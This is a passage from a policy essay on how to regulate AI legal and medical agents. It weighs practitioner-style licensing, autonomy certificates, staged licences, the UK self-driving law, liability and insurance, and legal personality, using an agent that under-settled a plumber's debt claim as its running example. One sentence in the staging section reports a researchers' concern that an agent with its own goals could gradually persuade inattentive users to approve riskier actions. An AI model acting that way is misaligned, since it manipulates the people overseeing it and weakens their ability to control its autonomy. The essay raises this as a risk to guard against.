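*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes licensing medical AI much as American states license nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a doctor's supervision. Testing would be only the first step. The paper argues that device approval suits narrow tools from a single manufacturer. But a newer system may combine one company's model, extra training by another and plug-ins from a third, "with no clear regulatory accountability", according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the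 University of Pennsylvania.

The developer would first apply for a core licence that defined what the AI was competent to do. Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner* explains that the AI would then complete an "AI residency", a period of supervised practice in an accredited clinic. Supervision would continue after the AI got its licence.

In an interview with Penn LDI, Bressman and another researcher, Bergman, described how this could work in a rural health centre that had lost most of its doctors. The AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. It would then handle a set number of patients while human clinicians reviewed its cases. It would get a licence only after both steps, and the licence would be limited to a defined range of work in that setting.

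Today's leading models would probably pass the written exam easily, so the residency would have to be the main test. It suits that role because real medical and legal cases are messier than exam questions. A legal agent might propose settlements in 1,000 real debt claims while a solicitor made the decisions. If the agent often matched payments to the wrong invoices, the solicitor would have a good chance of noticing before any client lost money.

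A regulator can also revoke a licence. The threat of losing one makes human professionals careful, but an AI has no career to lose, so the threat would have to work through the company that sells it. The licence would also cover every copy of the AI. If the SRA suspends a careless solicitor, perhaps 100 clients need a new one, but suspending a popular agent might interrupt 50,000 claims overnight, some of them days from a court deadline. The regulator might therefore wait too long before suspending a careless agent.

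Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, called the proposal "a clever thought experiment". In the summary of their editorial, they list the difficulties of defining the responsible parties and making sure that regulators have enough expertise. The first is serious because an AI that settles a claim badly can't pay a fine or compensation, as a human licensee can. The law would have to name a company as well, whose duties might then matter more than the AI's licence.

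The Cicero Institute, an American campaign group, has drafted a template for state legislators, the *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026). It would create a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice, three classes of licence and four levels of autonomy. The board would have to decide within 90 days of receiving a complete application, whereas Garfield waited eight months.

But the board would need a two-thirds majority to pass any rule restricting what AI may do. A later version, the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), defends this as protection against "professional turf wars". Doctors may well try to keep competitors out, but a regulator should be able to tighten its rules quickly after an accident, and the two-thirds rule would let a minority of the board prevent that.

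ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, another American model bill, takes a better approach. Its definition of clinical AI applies regardless of how autonomous the service is, so a company couldn't avoid regulation by calling its software advisory.

The SRA could not license an AI without a change in the law, because the Legal Services Act lets only persons do reserved work. It would also need a standard for what an AI should be able to do before it settles debt claims, and lawyers haven't agreed on one. An advocate of licensing, writing for Penn LDI, saw a similar problem in Utah's approach to AI prescribing, calling it "a haphazard template" that recalls medicine before doctors agreed on what proper training was.

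### Autonomy in stages

A regulator could instead leave the licence with the firm and control how much its AI does without human approval. The basic reason, given in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), is that a single standard for all agents would be too strict for software that follows a set workflow, too lax for software that acts independently, or both.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes "autonomy certificates" that state the highest level at which an agent may work, given its model, instructions, tools and operating environment. The levels correspond to the same five user roles that Mills describes, from operator at level one to observer at level five.

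To get a certificate, a developer gives an outside body a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent won't act above the stated level of autonomy. The outside body could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company. It runs its own private tests, then either issues the certificate or asks for changes. If the developer switches models or adds a tool, it has to renew the certificate, although a minor update could go through more quickly.

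Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to work out an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of the required success rate, a user begins approving or rejecting its actions, then gives more help in each round until the agent reaches that rate. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed.

The plumber's agent would probably be at level four, where the user is an approver and the agent works alone until it gets stuck or needs permission for something important. But an accurate level-four certificate could still fail to save the plumber £550, because it limits how independently the agent acts and doesn't guarantee that the agent can read a set of accounts.

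Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are important enough to need approval. In debt claims, the firm could use a fixed rule instead of leaving that decision to the language model. The rule could block any settlement below the invoice total until the client had confirmed how much the debtor still owed. The plumber would then have seen the £1,900 figure and probably remembered that the £500 was for the radiator. This check would cost almost nothing and wouldn't need a solicitor.

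A staged licence for debt claims might look like this, with each new power depending on evidence from the stage before:

| What the agent may do alone | What the firm must show first |
|---|---|
| Draft documents for people to approve | Good results in a private test of the whole system |
| Send reminders and letters before action | An outside solicitor's check of a large sample of drafts |
| File claims | Few letters to the wrong debtor or for the wrong sum |
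| Accept settlements within the client's limit | 1,000 proposed settlements that solicitors compared with their own decisions |

The stages are ordered by how hard each action is to undo, so settlements come last even though accepting an offer is a simpler technical task than drafting a claim.

The SRA could introduce something like this now, since it can attach conditions to a firm's licence at any time. The firm and its solicitors would remain responsible, as they are today. The conditions could require the firm to rerun a saved set of claims before it changed models, and to report within a few days any settlement based on wrong facts.

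The SRA would also need a faster way to stop an agent. It normally gives a firm 28 days' notice before suspending its licence, and an agent that produces 10,000 documents a month would produce more than 9,000 in that time. A condition that let the SRA stop settlements within a day, while the firm continued its other work, would be more useful than the power to close the firm.

Staging has weaknesses. Utah reviews Doctronic's prescription renewals in stages but set no pass mark for moving from one stage to the next. Incident reports also depend on somebody noticing the incident, and the plumber might never check. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent with goals of its own could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve riskier actions, in which case a long record of approvals would be a poor reason to give it more freedom.

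### What Britain did about cars

Britain already has a law for machines that act without anyone checking each decision. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a vehicle that passes a "self-driving test". To pass, the vehicle must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally using that feature. The government can later change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

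Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or the company that developed the driving software, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. That company must ensure the vehicle keeps passing the test for as long as it is on the road. If a vehicle travels with nobody in charge, as a robotaxi does, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

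Under the Act, the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, is also generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised feature is driving. If the car runs a red light, the regulator would deal with the company. The user must still take over when the car issues a valid request. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* describes this as a shift in responsibility from individual drivers to organisations. The SRA's approach to Garfield is close to the opposite, because it depends on named solicitors who answer for what the software does.

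The Act's *Explanatory Notes* (2024) set out the aim that authorised vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, the Department for Transport proposed making that level of safety the minimum. This standard is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A similar standard for legal agents would be more precise than the "reasonably competent human" that Young says the SRA had in mind for Garfield, because it would at least exclude solicitors who are tired or overworked.

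The department drafted ten principles about driving behaviour, which cover anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and staying within the vehicle's design limits, among other things. It decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Early British fleets will be too small to provide statistically significant results, and a fair benchmark would have to allow for different types of road. Collision figures would also arrive after the decision to authorise.

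The department could cite research by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, that found 85% fewer serious injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for legal agents, because their mistakes are harder to notice than crashes. If an agent settles for £550 too little, both sides may think the case went well.

Much of the Act has yet to take effect. Parliament passed it in May 2024, and the part on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. The consultation on the safety principles closed in September, and the government still has to consult on the details of authorisation. Full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated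 vehicles*. Britain therefore has no evidence yet of how well the entity's duties or the user's immunity work in practice.

### When a law firm rents its model

If Parliament copied this scheme for legal agents, little would change for a firm like Garfield, which builds its own product and already holds the licence. The scheme would matter more for LawFairy, which uses technology developed by a separate company that the SRA doesn't regulate. Making that company answer directly to the SRA seems sensible.

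The harder case is a general model rented from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A carmaker can test the whole vehicle, recall it and replace the part that failed, but the plumber's law firm can't retrain the model it rents, and the supplier may withdraw the version the firm tested. The supplier can change the model but doesn't know how the firm told the agent to match payments with invoices. Neither company could honestly promise that the whole system would keep passing a test.

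The Law Commission recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, and its earlier work led to the Automated Vehicles Act. It describes the same problem with an AI that diagnoses patients (Law Commission, 2025). The healthcare provider can stop using the system but may have had little control over its design. The company that prepared the data may have greatly influenced the system but is far removed from the patient.

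A car is also built for roads, and its authorisation can specify where and when it may drive itself. A general AI model, by contrast, might draft a court claim or plan a wedding. Making its developer responsible for every use would probably lead the company to raise its prices or forbid legal work. But if the developer had no responsibility at all, it would have little reason to fix a fault that affected only debt claims.

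The user's immunity doesn't transfer well to the solicitor either. A driver can't do much about a car's software, but the solicitor chose the agent and took on the client. If the law freed the solicitor from blame, the person best placed to insist on a rule about settlements would have less reason to do so. The client is more like the driver. The plumber, as the client, only ticked a box, and the firm shouldn't be able to blame them for the agent's bookkeeping.

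Regulators would do better to treat the company that assembles the whole system as the responsible entity and give the model's developer narrower duties. They could require the developer to disclose known weaknesses, give notice before changing or withdrawing a version, and help investigate failures.

Parliament could also copy the Act's independent investigators and its yearly report on how the self-driving fleet performs, which get less attention than the rest of the Act. An investigator who could see every firm's settlements might find 400 cases like the radiator payment.

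### Liability and insurance

Regulators could also let firms use whatever agents they like and make the firms pay for any harm the agents cause. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, a speech given in Sydney in August, Vos (2026) said that people would adopt AI more confidently if they knew who was liable when it went wrong.

Vos thought other legal systems were less clear on this. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing a proposed law on AI liability, and the EU now relies on a new directive about defective products. Vos expected the directive's treatment of software to cause confusion. American courts disagree about whether the constitutional right to free speech protects AI companies from claims.

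Vos has an interest in the comparison because he chairs the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), which promotes the use of English law. In July 2026 the taskforce published a legal statement on harm that nobody caused deliberately, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. Courts have decided very few cases about AI harm. The statement isn't binding, but lawyers expect judges to take it seriously.

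The UKJT concluded that existing English law is mostly adequate. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, who was in the expert group that supported the drafters, summarises the reasoning. A professional must use reasonable skill and care, and may be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model or failing to test it. As AI improves, a professional could also be negligent for not using it when competent colleagues would have.

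The plumber would therefore have a good claim against the law firm, which couldn't avoid liability by saying that the agent had acted alone. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the UKJT thinks that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Matching a payment to the wrong invoice is an ordinary bookkeeping mistake, so the firm should have foreseen it.

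The plumber might not recover the full £550. Courts can reduce damages if the person who suffered the loss was partly at fault, and one of the UKJT's examples is a user who doesn't step in when errors first appear. If the agent had sent a weekly summary showing £1,900 outstanding and the plumber had ignored it, a judge might put 20% of the blame on the plumber and award £440.

The company that made the underlying model would probably pay nothing. According to Whittaker, the UKJT thinks the developer of a narrow application is likely to be liable, but the developer of a general model usually isn't if the customer failed to test it for a particular use. So a law firm that rents a model may have to bear the loss unless its contract with the supplier provides otherwise.

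The UKJT left out how the law treats contracts that an AI makes. This matters here because if the settlement didn't bind the plumber, they could ask the building company for the remaining £550. But English law doesn't usually let people out of a deal because they misunderstood the facts, and the plumber had authorised the agent to settle, so a claim against the law firm looks more promising.

Negligence law also has a gap, because makers who took all reasonable precautions may not be liable even for a foreseeable injury. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures a child after its makers had tested it rigorously and followed every standard. A firm that had tested payment matching on thousands of claims might argue that it, too, had taken all reasonable precautions. The plumber's best answer would be that they had paid for a solicitor's service, and a competent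 solicitor would have asked what the £500 was for.

Under strict liability, the firm would be liable even if it wasn't at fault. At present, strict liability covers AI only in physical products such as robots. The Law Commission plans to review whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987 should treat pure software as a product. But that Act compensates people for injury and damaged property, so this change alone wouldn't help someone whose only loss was £550.

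A claim for a small loss is also hard to pursue. The Law Commission warns that a victim may need an expensive expert to explain why an AI did what it did, and that the developer may refuse to release the relevant data because it is a trade secret. The plumber could avoid much of this by going to the Legal Ombudsman, which someone who had bought the same agent from an unlicensed company could not do.

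Parliament could also require unlicensed companies that sell legal agents to carry insurance, as SRA-regulated firms already must. Insurers see losses from many firms, so they might spot a common fault before any one firm did.

But insurers have little history to base prices on, and they lose money only when someone makes a claim. Their cover could also run out. If the same fault cost 6,000 clients £550 each and the policy treated their losses as one claim, the £3.3 million total would exceed the usual minimum cover of £3 million.

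This approach protects opponents even less. If the building company really had paid £500 towards the boiler and the agent missed it, the agent might demand too much. The company generally couldn't sue the plumber's lawyers for negligence, because English lawyers don't normally owe a duty of care to the other side.

The Cicero Institute, a campaign group, wants to cap non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain, for companies testing medical AI in a sandbox. It hopes this will encourage companies to enter the market. A cap may well do that, but the most badly injured patients would bear much of the cost.

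### An AI that could be sued

The most radical option is to give the agent legal personality, so that the plumber could sue the agent itself. Legal personality is a set of rights and duties, such as the ability to own property, make contracts and appear in court. An entity doesn't need a human mind to have it. The law already gives versions of it to companies, and India has granted it to temples and New Zealand to a river.

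The Law Commission discussed legal personality for AI systems without recommending it, and listed three reasons in favour. Legal personality could fill gaps where no human or company is liable. It could encourage innovation by separating developers from some of the risk. It might also give AI systems a reason to behave safely, since they could be liable for the harm they caused.

The first reason is weak in the plumber's case because there is already a law firm to sue. The third reason assumes that an agent would care about losing a court case. A company avoids fines because its managers and shareholders want to keep their money, but a language model would respond to the threat of a fine only if someone had trained it to.

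The second reason is also the main objection. The Law Commission warns that AI systems could become "liability shields" for their developers. A firm might keep the fees from 100,000 settlements and tell the plumber to claim the £550 from an agent that has no money. Parliament could require each agent to hold money or insurance, but somebody would have to provide it. That would amount to compulsory insurance with an extra legal person added. In an open letter, a group of experts opposed legal personality for robots altogether, calling it ethically and legally inappropriate.

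Courts would also need a standard for judging the agent. The Law Commission asks whether a reasonable human professional is the right comparison for a system that may be better than people at some things and worse at others. It doubts that any current AI is advanced enough to warrant legal personality, though it expects interest in the idea to grow.

The court would then have to decide which agent was being sued. Thousands of copies of the same model may be settling claims at once, each under a different firm's instructions. If the plumber's law firm replaced the model in June, a judge hearing the case in July would also have to decide whether the new agent was the same legal person as the one that accepted £1,850 in May.
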